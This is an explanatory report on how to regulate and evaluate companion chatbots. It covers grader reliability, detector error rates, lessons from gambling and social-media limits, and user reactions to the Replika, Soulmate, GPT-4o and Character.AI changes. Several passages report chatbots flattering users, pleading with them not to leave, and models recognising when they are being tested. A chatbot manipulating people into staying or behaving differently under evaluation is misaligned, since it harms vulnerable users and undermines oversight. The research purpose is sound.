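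OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests in 2025, according to its *GPT-5.1*. A model grades whether replies break the company's own policies on unhealthy attachment, as the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* reports a more recent test of voice models, in which the score rose from 0.72 for the older system to 0.91 for its replacement. OpenAI used deliberately difficult artificial prompts and warns that the scores don't represent all real traffic.

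### How far graders agree

In ImpactBench, the model grader matched the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases compared. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement of 83.3% and the reported kappa of 0.667 imply that chance agreement was about 50%, since (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667. The grader's agreement was therefore about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

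The experts agreed less with one another. On the four criteria that several of them rated, any two gave the same verdict between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time. When the grader judged the same 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict every time in only 82.5% of them. For about one conversation in six, then, a company could pass or fail depending on which run a regulator used. The grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the chatbots tested, and it shared the top two places overall with another OpenAI model. Given the bias that Liu and colleagues measured, a grader from another developer should check that ranking.

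Careful training helps human raters judge transcripts consistently. For *From Reliance to Overreliance*, five researchers practised on the same transcripts and discussed their disagreements before coding the rest. Their median agreement on signs of overreliance was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest, at 0.53, on whether someone was returning to the chatbot compulsively, which is hard to tell from a single conversation.

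### When harmless replies form a harmful pattern

"Skip the party and rest" is reasonable advice when Dana is exhausted, but if the chatbot gives it every weekend for a winter, Dana may lose touch with friends, even though each reply made sense at the time. *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes a real user whose chatbot kept expressing support and admiration, and who then felt guilty for not making more time for the chatbot. A grader who read those replies one at a time might find nothing wrong with them.

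A single warning sign is also weak evidence of harm. The researchers found at least one sign of overreliance in 72 of 114 conversations but visible harm in only 12, so at most one in six conversations with a sign also showed harm. They therefore recommend acting on signs that recur or appear together, such as growing dependence and a loss of other support.

To track such patterns over months, researchers would need to link each person's conversations across sessions, with dates and times. Few existing collections allow this. Only 63 participants in that study supplied usable times, and half of their histories covered less than about two and a half hours. Researchers would also have to ask people about sleep, friendships and mood, which the chats may not reveal.

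The records would be a serious intrusion on privacy, because they would contain intimate details about users, and about partners and relatives who never agreed to take part. A company that had a list of users who were becoming dependent could also use it to keep them engaged. Conversations that volunteers donate to independent researchers would be a safer source, especially if the researchers analysed them on their own computers, as this team did. But volunteers may differ from other users, and if a company keeps less chat history to protect privacy, auditors have less to check.

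### What a detector gets wrong

Suppose 2% of a million replies break a rule. A detector catches 90% of the violations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the acceptable replies (its specificity).

| | Breaks the rule | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 27% of flagged replies break the rule. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 49 acceptable replies for every violation. For even half of its flags to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of about 98.2%. For rarer behaviour, such as the crisis messages that routing software is designed to detect, an even smaller share of flags would be correct.

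Published accuracy scores can hide this. *From Reliance to Overreliance* reports satisfactory detection of 12 out of 14 behaviours, but its test sets had one positive example for every four negative ones. On such a set, about 82% of the flags raised by the detector in the table would be correct. The researchers warn that their scores do not predict precision in ordinary use.

Automatic blocking would therefore suppress 49,000 acceptable replies, probably including many borderline ones such as comfort after a death. Someone who received 40 acceptable replies a day would lose two on average. The user might not notice if the app generated another reply, but a grieving person could feel rejected if it ended the conversation. *From Reliance to Overreliance* argues that more severe action should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify drastic action.

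Auditing can tolerate more errors, because an auditor needs the overall rate of violations and not a correct verdict on every reply. If the detector's error rates are known, the auditor can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct 2%. But if the auditor wrongly believed the false alarm rate was 6%, the estimate would fall to 0.8%.

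Having people rate a random sample avoids that problem if they can agree on the rule. In 2,000 replies, they would expect to find about 40 violations, or 2%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.6 percentage points. The margin would be wider if a few users accounted for most violations. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, five transcripts contained 61% of the user messages that showed overreliance, so an auditor should sample many users as well as many replies.

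### Three standards of proof

A regulator investigating whether an app pressures people to stay could ask for three kinds of proof.

| Standard | Evidence that the app pressures people to stay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden output | One transcript containing "Please don't leave me" | Punishes rare mistakes and misses patterns |
| Measured tendency | The share of several hundred test goodbyes that produce a plea | Depends on the test conversations and the graders |
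| Measured effect | A trial showing that the pleas leave users worse off | Slow and expensive, and the product may change first |

A forbidden-output standard, which counts any single banned reply as a breach, works for rules that leave little to interpretation, such as a ban on claiming to be human. It is a poor fit for flattery because any chatbot that sends millions of replies will sometimes overpraise someone.

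Measuring a tendency means counting how often the behaviour occurs, as De Freitas and colleagues did when they said goodbye to each companion app 200 times. A regulator would need to set the acceptable rate in advance and allow for sampling error. It should also keep some test conversations secret, because a company could train its model to pass the ones it knows. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a regulator should compare test results with a sample of real conversations.

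Proof of an effect comes closest to showing harm, but it requires a comparison. Knox and colleagues define harm against two alternatives: a world without the companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. An app could leave lonely people better off than they would be with no companion, but worse off than they would be with the same app without the pleas. The regulator would have to decide which comparison to use.

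Detecting small effects also requires large trials. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 ÷ d² people, where d is the expected difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would therefore take about 1,600 people per group. If the trial lasted months, the company might replace the model before it ended.

For most rules about a chatbot's manner, the most workable way to judge a company is probably to measure how often its chatbot behaves in the way the rule covers. Trials of how a behaviour affects users are better suited to deciding whether a rule is worth having, since one good trial of chatbots pleading with users not to leave could inform the rules for every app that does this.

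## What happened when other products were redesigned to hold people less?

Governments and companies have tried to make slot machines, video games and social media less absorbing. In a few cases use fell sharply, while in others people dismissed the limit, evaded it or moved to another product. The best evidence comes from gambling, because online operators record every bet and money lost is a direct measure of harm. But most gambling rules took effect across a whole country at once, so researchers could only compare the months before and after, with no comparison group still under the old rules.

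### Slower online slots in Britain

In an online slot game, a player bets repeatedly on spins of symbols. In October 2021, Britain's gambling regulator began requiring each spin to last at least 2.5 seconds. It also banned autoplay, which starts the next spin without a click, and "slam stops", which let players cut a spin short. Games could no longer use effects that celebrate a loss as a win, such as a fanfare when someone stakes £1 and gets 40p back. They had to show how long a session had lasted and how much the player had spent.

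The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) compares the six months before the rules with the six months after, using operators' records of more than 430 million sessions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Spins with a stake above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Accounts losing more than £1,000 in a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |
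| Sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Total spins in six months | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |

The average session became less intense. Dividing total spins by sessions gives about 182 spins per session before the rules and 155 after, a fall of 15%. But there were 20% more sessions, so total spins rose slightly and slot revenue kept growing. The number of sessions longer than an hour also rose by about 6%, although they made up a smaller share of all sessions. The figures do not show whether the extra sessions came from new players or from existing ones playing more often.

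The regulator looked for workarounds and found few. Players did not raise their stakes to make up for slower spins, and revenue from other gambling products did not jump. In surveys, the share of slot players who used several tabs, browsers or accounts at once fell from 31% to 22%. Some people who complained about losing autoplay pointed out that it could be replaced by "auto-clicker" software, which operators cannot detect. Players did not seem to enjoy slots less. Before the change, 66% said they enjoyed them, compared with 73% about five months after it. In both surveys, a third reported a recent gambling binge.

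It is hard to say how much of this the rules caused, because some companies had already made the same changes voluntarily, others had capped stakes, and the pandemic was still affecting how people gambled. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of speed better. Researchers randomly assigned 1,002 experienced online gamblers to play roulette at normal speed or in a slower version. Those playing the slower version bet less money but spent more time playing. Slowing a product can therefore reduce one kind of harm while increasing the time people spend on it.

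Britain has since extended the approach to other online casino games. According to the law firm Wiggin, the new rules set a minimum of five seconds per game and ban autoplay on all online gambling products.

### Two cuts in maximum stakes

In April 2019 Britain also cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals, the gaming machines in betting shops, from £100 to £2. Revenue from the machines fell by 45%, according to the University of Birmingham's *Harmful impacts of gambling*.

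The university also credits the cut with reducing gambling-related harm, but a fall in revenue from one kind of machine cannot establish that, because people may have moved their losses to other forms of gambling. Before the change, the government expected £1.3 billion of the £1.8 billion people lost on the terminals each year to move in this way, according to The Independent.

The second cap limits stakes on online slots to £5 per spin for adults since April 2025, and to £2 for those aged 18 to 24 since May 2025. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months a year earlier, just before these limits took effect. The share of sessions longer than an hour fell from 5.9% to 4.4%, and the average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82. But the number of sessions rose by 18%, and total losses on slots rose by 12% to £773 million. Active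 accounts grew by only 6%, so the average loss per account rose.

Some operators changed how they measure session length during the year, so session figures are less reliable than those for total losses. There was no obvious shift to machines in betting shops, where revenue was flat. An independent evaluation should help separate the effect of the caps from the market's growth, and the Gambling Commission expected its first findings by the end of 2026.

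The £5 cap on online slots could affect far fewer bets than the 2019 cut, which lowered the maximum stake by 98% on a machine known for large, fast losses. When the regulator assessed online slots after the 2021 changes, only 3.3% of spins had a stake above £2, so a £5 cap would have affected very few of them.

### Norway replaces its slot machines

Norway went further and removed its slot machines. In the early 2000s it had about 19,000, many in supermarkets, shopping centres and bus stations. The government stopped the machines from accepting banknotes in July 2006 and removed them a year later. From 2009 the state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, replaced them with about a fifth as many machines. Players needed a personal card to use the new machines, so the company could enforce a maximum loss and players could exclude themselves.

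*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) used telephone surveys of about 28,000 people to estimate how many Norwegians had gambled in the past year.

| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
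| Foreign gambling websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino games, bingo and scratch cards | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Few people seem to have replaced slot machines with something else. The share of people playing them fell by 17.2 percentage points between the first two periods, while the three alternatives in the table grew by a combined 2.1 points, even assuming nobody took up more than one. Calls to the national gambling helpline fell by nearly 70%, from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, and the money Norwegians lost on all gambling fell by a third.

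The improvement did not fully last. The share of Norwegians with moderate or serious gambling problems was 5.5% in 2005, 3.0% in 2013 and 4.5% in 2019, though the surveys used somewhat different methods. The later rise coincided with the growth of a new substitute, gambling on mobile phones. The share of gamblers who used a phone to gamble rose from 17% in 2015 to 49% in 2019. Norsk Tipping started offering online casino games with compulsory loss limits in 2014, to draw players away from foreign sites. Participation on those sites then stayed roughly level, although more people gambled online overall.

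The analysis had no comparison country. Gambling also became less common in Sweden and Denmark over a similar period, though the decline in Sweden was more gradual. Survey response rates were very low, at about 10% in 2010. Still, a long-term decline or a change in who answered the phone would not easily explain why slot gambling collapsed in the years when the machines stopped taking banknotes and were then removed.

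After Norway banned banknotes in slot machines, teenagers played the machines 20% less often and the proportion with gambling problems fell by 20%, according to a survey of about 60,000 teenagers summarised in *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*. But in an Australian study from the same review, limiting machines to notes of $20 or less had no effect on any aspect of gambling. A likely reason for the difference is that Norwegians had to fetch coins, whereas Australians could insert another $20 note.

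Reducing the number of gambling machines can also fail. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* reports that gambling revenue rose when South Australia cut the number of machines each venue could have. Most gamblers noticed there were fewer machines, but they could still use the ones that remained, and only a minority said they gambled less.

### Warnings, breaks and spending limits

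Gambling companies have also tried milder measures, some of which resemble the reminders and break prompts now required of chatbots. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies of messages that interrupt play. On average, the messages changed gambling behaviour by about 0.5 standard deviations, usually considered a moderate effect. Most of the studies were done in laboratories, often with students who were not risking their own money.

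A real gambling site began showing people a message when they had played 1,000 slot games in a row. Of the 4,205 sessions that reached this point, 45 ended there, compared with 5 of 4,220 before the site introduced the message. The message made stopping about nine times as common, but 99% of sessions continued. A more detailed version added that few people play so long and that the chance of winning does not increase. After this version, 1.4% of sessions ended, compared with 0.7% after a simple message.

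Bjørseth and colleagues found larger effects for personal messages, such as telling players they had reached their own limit, than for general facts about gambling. But they could not tell whether messages help people who already have a gambling problem, and only two studies followed up with participants. Riley and colleagues reviewed newer studies and describe the evidence on pop-up messages as mixed. In one study, negative messages were associated with more gambling.

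Compulsory breaks seem to need to be long to reduce gambling. In Norway, a 90-second break after an hour's play did not reduce gambling among 7,190 players. Another European operator imposed a 60-minute break on anyone who had made ten deposits within 24 hours. On days with such a break, 45% of the British customers studied stopped gambling because of it, compared with 0.1% otherwise. Some may have continued on another company's site, which the operator's records would not show. Breaks of a few minutes might even be counterproductive. In a laboratory experiment with 141 gambling students, cravings rose after a three-minute break and more after an eight-minute one.

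Spending limits can help people who set them, but few do so unprompted. In data on almost 50,000 online gamblers described by Riley and colleagues, 1.31% set a voluntary deposit limit. The heaviest gamblers who set one reduced their spending more than others. In another study, reminders raised the share who set a limit about ninefold, from 0.08% to 0.71%.

Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-setting in online gambling*, cite Canadian records in which people who could not override their limits cut their spending more than people who could. They also report that some operators have let customers set "limits" of millions of euros a month. Of the 30 European countries they compared, 27 had laws on limits, but only Germany had one that covered several licensed companies together, capping a person's total deposits at €1,000 a month. In most other countries, a gambler who reaches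 the limit at one company can open an account at another.

Norsk Tipping's customers cannot lose more than 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month. In a survey of 2,352 customers soon after the company introduced a compulsory limit, very few said they gambled elsewhere after reaching it (*Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*). Customers who had left the company would have been unlikely to answer. Norway's regulator warned in 2026 that players who reach their limits may move to illegal offshore sites, according to SBC News' *Norsk Tipping told to curb enthusiasm of its KongKasino brand* (2026).

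### Two national rules for video games

China set much stricter time limits. From November 2019, people under 18 could play online games for up to 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 pm and 8 am. In 2021 the government cut the allowance to one hour in the evening on Fridays, weekends and holidays.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, tested whether heavy play became rarer after China's 2019 rules. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. They used records of 7.04 billion hours of play from Unity, whose software many games run on. Shen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that these records came from 2.4 billion Chinese gamers, more than China's population, presumably because one person can have several profiles. After the rules took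 effect, a profile was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week. The researchers considered this increase too small to matter in practice, and found no reduction after the 2021 rules either.

The result shows that heavy play did not become rarer overall, but it cannot show how much children played, because the records did not include players' ages. If minors accounted for 10% of heavy play and the rules halved that amount, total heavy play would fall by only 5%, which a modest increase among adults could offset. The study also covers only one segment of the industry, as its authors stress, and smaller companies may have ignored rules that large ones followed.

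Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time people spent on its Chinese games in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. But a child who plays on a parent's account counts as an adult in such figures. The two sources are therefore compatible with a large reduction in play by minors, widespread evasion, or a mix of both. Measuring the policy's effect properly would require surveying children, including about what they did with the time they saved.

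The failure is easier to identify in Belgium, where the gambling regulator decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes, which are in-game purchases with random contents, broke the law. Some large companies complied. Electronic Arts, for instance, stopped selling the currency that players used to buy random packs in its football games. But *Breaking Ban* (Xiao, 2023) found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still made money from random purchases. An earlier count in Britain, which had no ban, found 77.

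Belgium's ban on loot boxes provides little evidence about whether removing them would help players, because most of the leading games still contained them. The regulator had rarely enforced the ban. A company that obeyed it gave up revenue that its competitors continued to earn. The ban may also have left parents worse informed if they assumed that games sold in Belgium no longer contained loot boxes.

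### Phones and social media

The app one sec is designed for people who want to use their phones less. When they open a distracting app, one sec interrupts them, asks them to take a breath, shows how often they have recently tried to open that app, and offers to close it. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. The users closed the distracting app in 36% of cases, and by the sixth week they were trying to open it 37% less often than in the first.

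Those users had chosen to install one sec and there was no comparison group, so the figures probably overstate its effect on people in general. The researchers also ran a randomised online experiment to separate the effects of its parts. The option to turn back had the largest effect, the delay had a smaller one, and the message encouraging reflection did not help.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) provide stronger evidence about self-set limits in *Digital Addiction*, a trial with about 2,000 American adults. They randomly gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Over twelve weeks, people with the tool used the apps studied, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, for 22 minutes (16%) less per day. Nobody had to set a limit, so the average includes people who made little use of the tool. But everyone had agreed to join a study of their phone use, so they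 may have been more interested in cutting down than most people.

Other trials paid people to give up a platform entirely. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had Americans deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. This freed about an hour a day. Participants spent more time seeing friends and family and watching television alone, and did not replace Facebook with other online activities. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they used Facebook less after the trial ended. In a much larger study around the 2020 election, deactivating Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.04.

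These effects are small for such a drastic change, and similar in size to the fall in loneliness when people gave up AI assistants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. A limit that only reduces use of a platform would probably help the average user less, although it might do more for someone who loses sleep because of the platform.

A prompt that users can dismiss is at the other extreme. In 2023 TikTok gave all users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could pass by entering a passcode. In the company's own tests, average daily use fell only from 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024 after they emerged in a lawsuit by Kentucky.

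Regulators have started to treat such tools as insufficient. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It said the app's time-management tools were easy to dismiss and suggested changes to the basic design, including effective breaks and switching off infinite scroll over time. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Such a verdict can push companies to change their products, but it does not establish which changes would have protected her.

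### What separated the limits that worked

The table compares the clearest cases. A measure "worked" if it reduced the use or spending it targeted, which is easier to show than a lasting benefit to people's lives.

| Measure | Who had it? | Could people carry on regardless? | Was a substitute close at hand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's removal of slot machines | Everyone | No | Few at first; many once phones spread | Large fall |
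| 2.5-second spins in Britain | All players of licensed online slots | Yes, but more slowly | Further sessions | Less play per session, no fall in total play |
| 60-minute gambling break | Customers who made ten deposits in a day | Not on that site | Other gambling sites | Many stopped for the day |
| Message after 1,000 games | Everyone who reached that point | Yes, with a click | None needed | About 1% stopped |
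| Voluntary deposit limits | About 1% of customers | Sometimes | Other gambling sites | Less spending by heavy gamblers who set one |
| Self-set phone limits | Volunteers in a trial | Often | Other apps and devices | 16% less use |
| TikTok's 60-minute default | All users under 18 | Yes, with a passcode | None needed | About 1% less use |
| China's playing hours | Minors, if the game knew their age | Probably, on an adult's account | Other accounts and games | No fall in heavy play overall |
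| Belgium's loot-box ban | Everyone, in theory | Yes, in most leading games | None needed | Little compliance |

A default limit does little if people can dismiss it at once. TikTok's prompt applied to all users under 18 but cut average daily use by only about 1%, and the message shown after 1,000 slot games ended about 1% of the sessions in which it appeared. Measures that stopped people from continuing, such as imposing an hour's break or removing a machine, had much larger effects.

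One sec seems to contradict this, because its users could always continue to the app and often did not. They probably stopped because they had already decided to use certain apps less, and the interruption reminded them of that decision at a useful moment. A teenager who has made no such decision will see the same interruption as an obstacle. Dismissible prompts are therefore a reasonable way to help people who ask for them, but they do little to protect people who do not think they have a problem.

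Enforcement matters as much as strictness. Belgium's ban was stricter on paper than Britain's rules for slots, which left the games on sale. But British operators needed a licence, independent laboratories tested their new games, and the regulator collected their data. Belgium's regulator would have had to pursue hundreds of companies, many of them abroad, that did not see themselves as gambling businesses.

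Substitutes can undo the effect of even a strict, well-enforced rule. Norway removed its gambling machines in 2007, the year the first iPhone went on sale, when few Norwegians gambled online. If a government did the same today, people could switch to gambling on their phones. People can also make up for shorter sessions by playing more of them, as they did on British slots, so anyone evaluating a limit needs to measure total use as well as the length of each session.

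### How far the comparison applies to chatbots

Some chatbot features have close parallels in these products. The fanfare that followed a losing spin served only to give players a false impression, and the regulator could remove it without changing the odds or the rules of the game. Chatbot lines such as "I missed you" and "There is something I have wanted to tell you" are similar. A chatbot can answer the same questions without them, as Flourish's plain goodbyes suggest. Daily-use counters and unprompted notifications are also add-ons, and a company can switch them off as a slot operator switches off autoplay.

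The comparison is weaker for a chatbot's attention, sympathy and memory of what someone said. For a person who wants company, these are the service. Removing them from a companion chatbot is more like removing the football from a football game than removing its loot boxes. Gambling regulators have rarely faced this problem, because players can still enjoy a slot game limited to one spin every 2.5 seconds, and surveys suggest that most do.

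Slowing down a slot game has no obvious equivalent for chatbots either. A slot game consists of identical bets that each lose money on average, so fewer spins per minute mean smaller losses per minute. Messages to a chatbot are not uniform in this way, since a user may ask for a recipe in one and confess suicidal thoughts in the next. Most users would hardly notice a 2.5-second wait before each reply, and a much longer one would make the chatbot less useful for every purpose. A delay could also look like a person typing, which would strengthen the impression of humanness that limits on human-like cues are meant to weaken. The nearest workable equivalent is friction before a session opens, as with the app one sec, though nobody seems to have tested this on companion chatbots.

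Partial limits may also work differently for chatbots than for gambling. Roughly, the lower the stakes and the longer the breaks, the less people gamble. But Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so toning down an extravagant persona might make people more attached to it.

Limits on chatbots also need different measures of success from limits on gambling. If someone who gambles too much loses £100 less, the household is £100 better off, but the value to Dana of spending an hour less with a chatbot depends on what the chatbot was providing and what replaces it. Month-long trials have found little average effect of a chatbot's manner on mental health, so a fall in minutes or messages would be weak evidence that a limit had helped. A regulator that used gambling's measures could count shorter sessions as a success when the limit had only left lonely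 users with less company.

Finding a substitute is in some ways easier for chatbot users than for gamblers. There are dozens of apps, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a freely downloadable model that no regulator supervises. Most services also do not know who their users are. A time limit that followed people from one company to another, as Germany's gambling deposit limit does, would require a shared record of who talks to chatbots and for how long. Many people would consider that intrusion worse than the problem it addressed.

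A slot player can get much the same experience from any slot machine, but someone attached to a particular companion chatbot may not accept another in its place. New users would probably drift towards whichever apps remained unrestricted, as gamblers do. Long-standing users might stay and be hurt most by the change.

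## Can a limit be undone, and what does a change do to people already attached?

A mistaken limit does less damage if it can be undone. Undoing it could mean repealing the rule, restoring the product or waiting for the effects on users to fade, and any of these can happen without the others. A legislature might repeal a ban on affectionate chatbots after the company that made them has closed. A company might restore an old model in a day, but a user may already have spent a month grieving its loss. Delaying a limit can also have lasting effects, because people who become dependent in the meantime may not recover once the limit is imposed.

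### Settings, models, memories and statutes

An operator can switch off a break reminder or raise a daily cap within hours. Restoring a model's earlier conversational style takes longer and is possible only if the company kept the old version. OpenAI had kept the earlier version of GPT-4o, so in April 2025 it could replace the flattering update in about a day.

GPT-4o's later history shows how incomplete a restoration can be. After OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, developers could still use it through the API, which lets other software run the company's models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that four days later OpenAI withdrew the API version that followed ChatGPT's updates. The newest fixed version available dated from November 2024. Someone who missed the GPT-4o of mid-2025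 could therefore still reach a model called GPT-4o, though its manner would probably be somewhat different.

| What changed | How to undo it | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| A setting, such as a daily cap | The operator switches it back | Little, apart from users who have left |
| A retrained or replaced model | The company brings back a saved version and pays to run it | The old manner, if nobody kept that version |
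| Deleted memories | The operator or the user restores a copy | The whole shared history, if there is no copy |
| A statute | The legislature repeals it or lets it expire | Products and features that companies dropped while it was in force |

Legislators can keep a statute provisional with a sunset clause, which makes it expire on a set date unless they renew it, or a review clause, which requires someone to assess it by a set date but leaves it in force. A sunset clause gives better protection against a mistaken rule that nobody gets round to repealing, but a useful rule can lapse because of an unrelated political deadlock. Companies may also put off expensive changes if they expect the law to expire.

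Either clause helps only if better evidence exists by the deadline. If a rule applies to every user from the same day, researchers have no comparison group, as happened with most gambling rules. Introducing the rule to different groups of users on randomly chosen dates would give them one.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

The best-documented removal followed an order from a regulator. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority told Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Paying users had been able to flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companions, which now replied "let's change the subject" instead.

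*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts written in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023.

| Measure | Before the removal | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |

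The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, so the season does not explain the change. Some of the anger was about money, but much of the sadness was about the companion. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled sad. They judged that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and that 40 linked it to the total loss of the user's Replika.

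The posts do not show how common such distress was. Replika had about 2.5 million active users, but only 3,784 people wrote these posts, and users who were not bothered by the removal had little reason to post. The number of posts also quadrupled after the removal, so distress on the forums may have risen partly because upset people came there to post.

The posts also don't show how long the distress lasted. The share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level on almost every day until the data ended, nearly a month after the removal. On 24 March, seven weeks after the removal, Replika let people who had joined before 1 February go back to their original companions, including the erotic role-play. The last post in the study was written more than three weeks before that, so the data can't show whether the restoration ended the distress.

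De Freitas and colleagues tested whether an option to go back helps by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. In one version, the companion became cold and rejected the user's attempts to spend time together. On a 100-point scale, these users rated the mourning they expected to feel at 51 if the change was permanent and 39 if they could return to the old companion. Users who imagined an update that changed nothing gave a rating of 8. The option to return therefore reduced the extra mourning users expected by only about a quarter.

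In a similar experiment, users imagined a companion that had simply become better at understanding language. Expected mourning was slightly higher than with no change (21 compared with 14). Lifting a limit also changes the companion, so it might upset some people who have got used to the limited version. Both experiments measured what people expected to feel, which may differ from what they would feel after a real update.

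### Soulmate closes

Replika's users could still talk to a changed companion, but months later another companion app, Soulmate, shut down with about a week's notice and no help with the transition. Banks collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the closure. Many described it as a death, some literally, and many tried to recreate their companion on another service. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, explains that users who saw the companion as a personality that could move tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who saw it as bound to the app grieved for an irreversible loss.

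Answers from 58 people who chose to write about the closure of the Soulmate app suggest that a limit on one app may lead its most attached users to rebuild the same relationship somewhere with fewer protections. A self-selected group this small cannot represent all of Soulmate's users.

### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reversed the removal within 24 hours after paying customers complained, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire the model permanently. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some users needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model. By early 2026 only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it each day, though Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports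 that some of them strongly opposed the retirement. If ChatGPT still had the 700 million weekly users OpenAI counted in August 2025, 0.1% would be about 700,000 people.

Researchers have mostly studied the protests through posts on the social network X, and their results vary widely with the posts they chose:

- Lai examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025 that used the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks.
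- Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, examined 150 posts from two days that August, most of them from X. The share expressing attachment was 38% in English and 78% in Japanese.

Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts, so a few prolific writers could strongly affect the percentages. Naito attributes the gap between languages to culture, but differences in who posts on X in each country could also explain it.

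Lai argues that losing the choice of model helped turn private disappointment into an organised protest. One user compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent snatching away their child's plate. The analysis can show only that the two kinds of complaint occurred together. But the argument is plausible, because many people wanted GPT-4o to remain an option and did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.

A simple comparison of the two removals would be a misleading test of whether notice softens a loss. The first was sudden and the second, in February, came with two weeks' warning, but by then the most attached users had already lost the model once and many others had moved on. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts written between August 2025 and March 2026. They show that the campaign lasted for months, but not how long any individual grieved.

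A comparison with Replika suggests that the effect of a change depends on the kind of relationship users have with the chatbot. In his later review, De Freitas reports that Replika's removal of erotic role-play produced more sadness and more language about poor mental health than the switch to GPT-5 did. In both cases, users who described the chatbot as a partner or other attachment figure were more likely to express poor mental health.

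### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for people under 18 is the closest precedent for the laws that protect minors. The company announced on 29 October 2025 that the ban would take effect by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit in the following weeks. Minors could still make images and reread their old conversations, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

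A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some children might harm themselves when they lost access, and asked the state to issue a public warning (KQED, *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*). *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that some users later described the ban as "absolute hell", but still calls it a much-needed intervention. No published study seems to have measured self-harm, sleep or loneliness among the affected minors before and after the ban.

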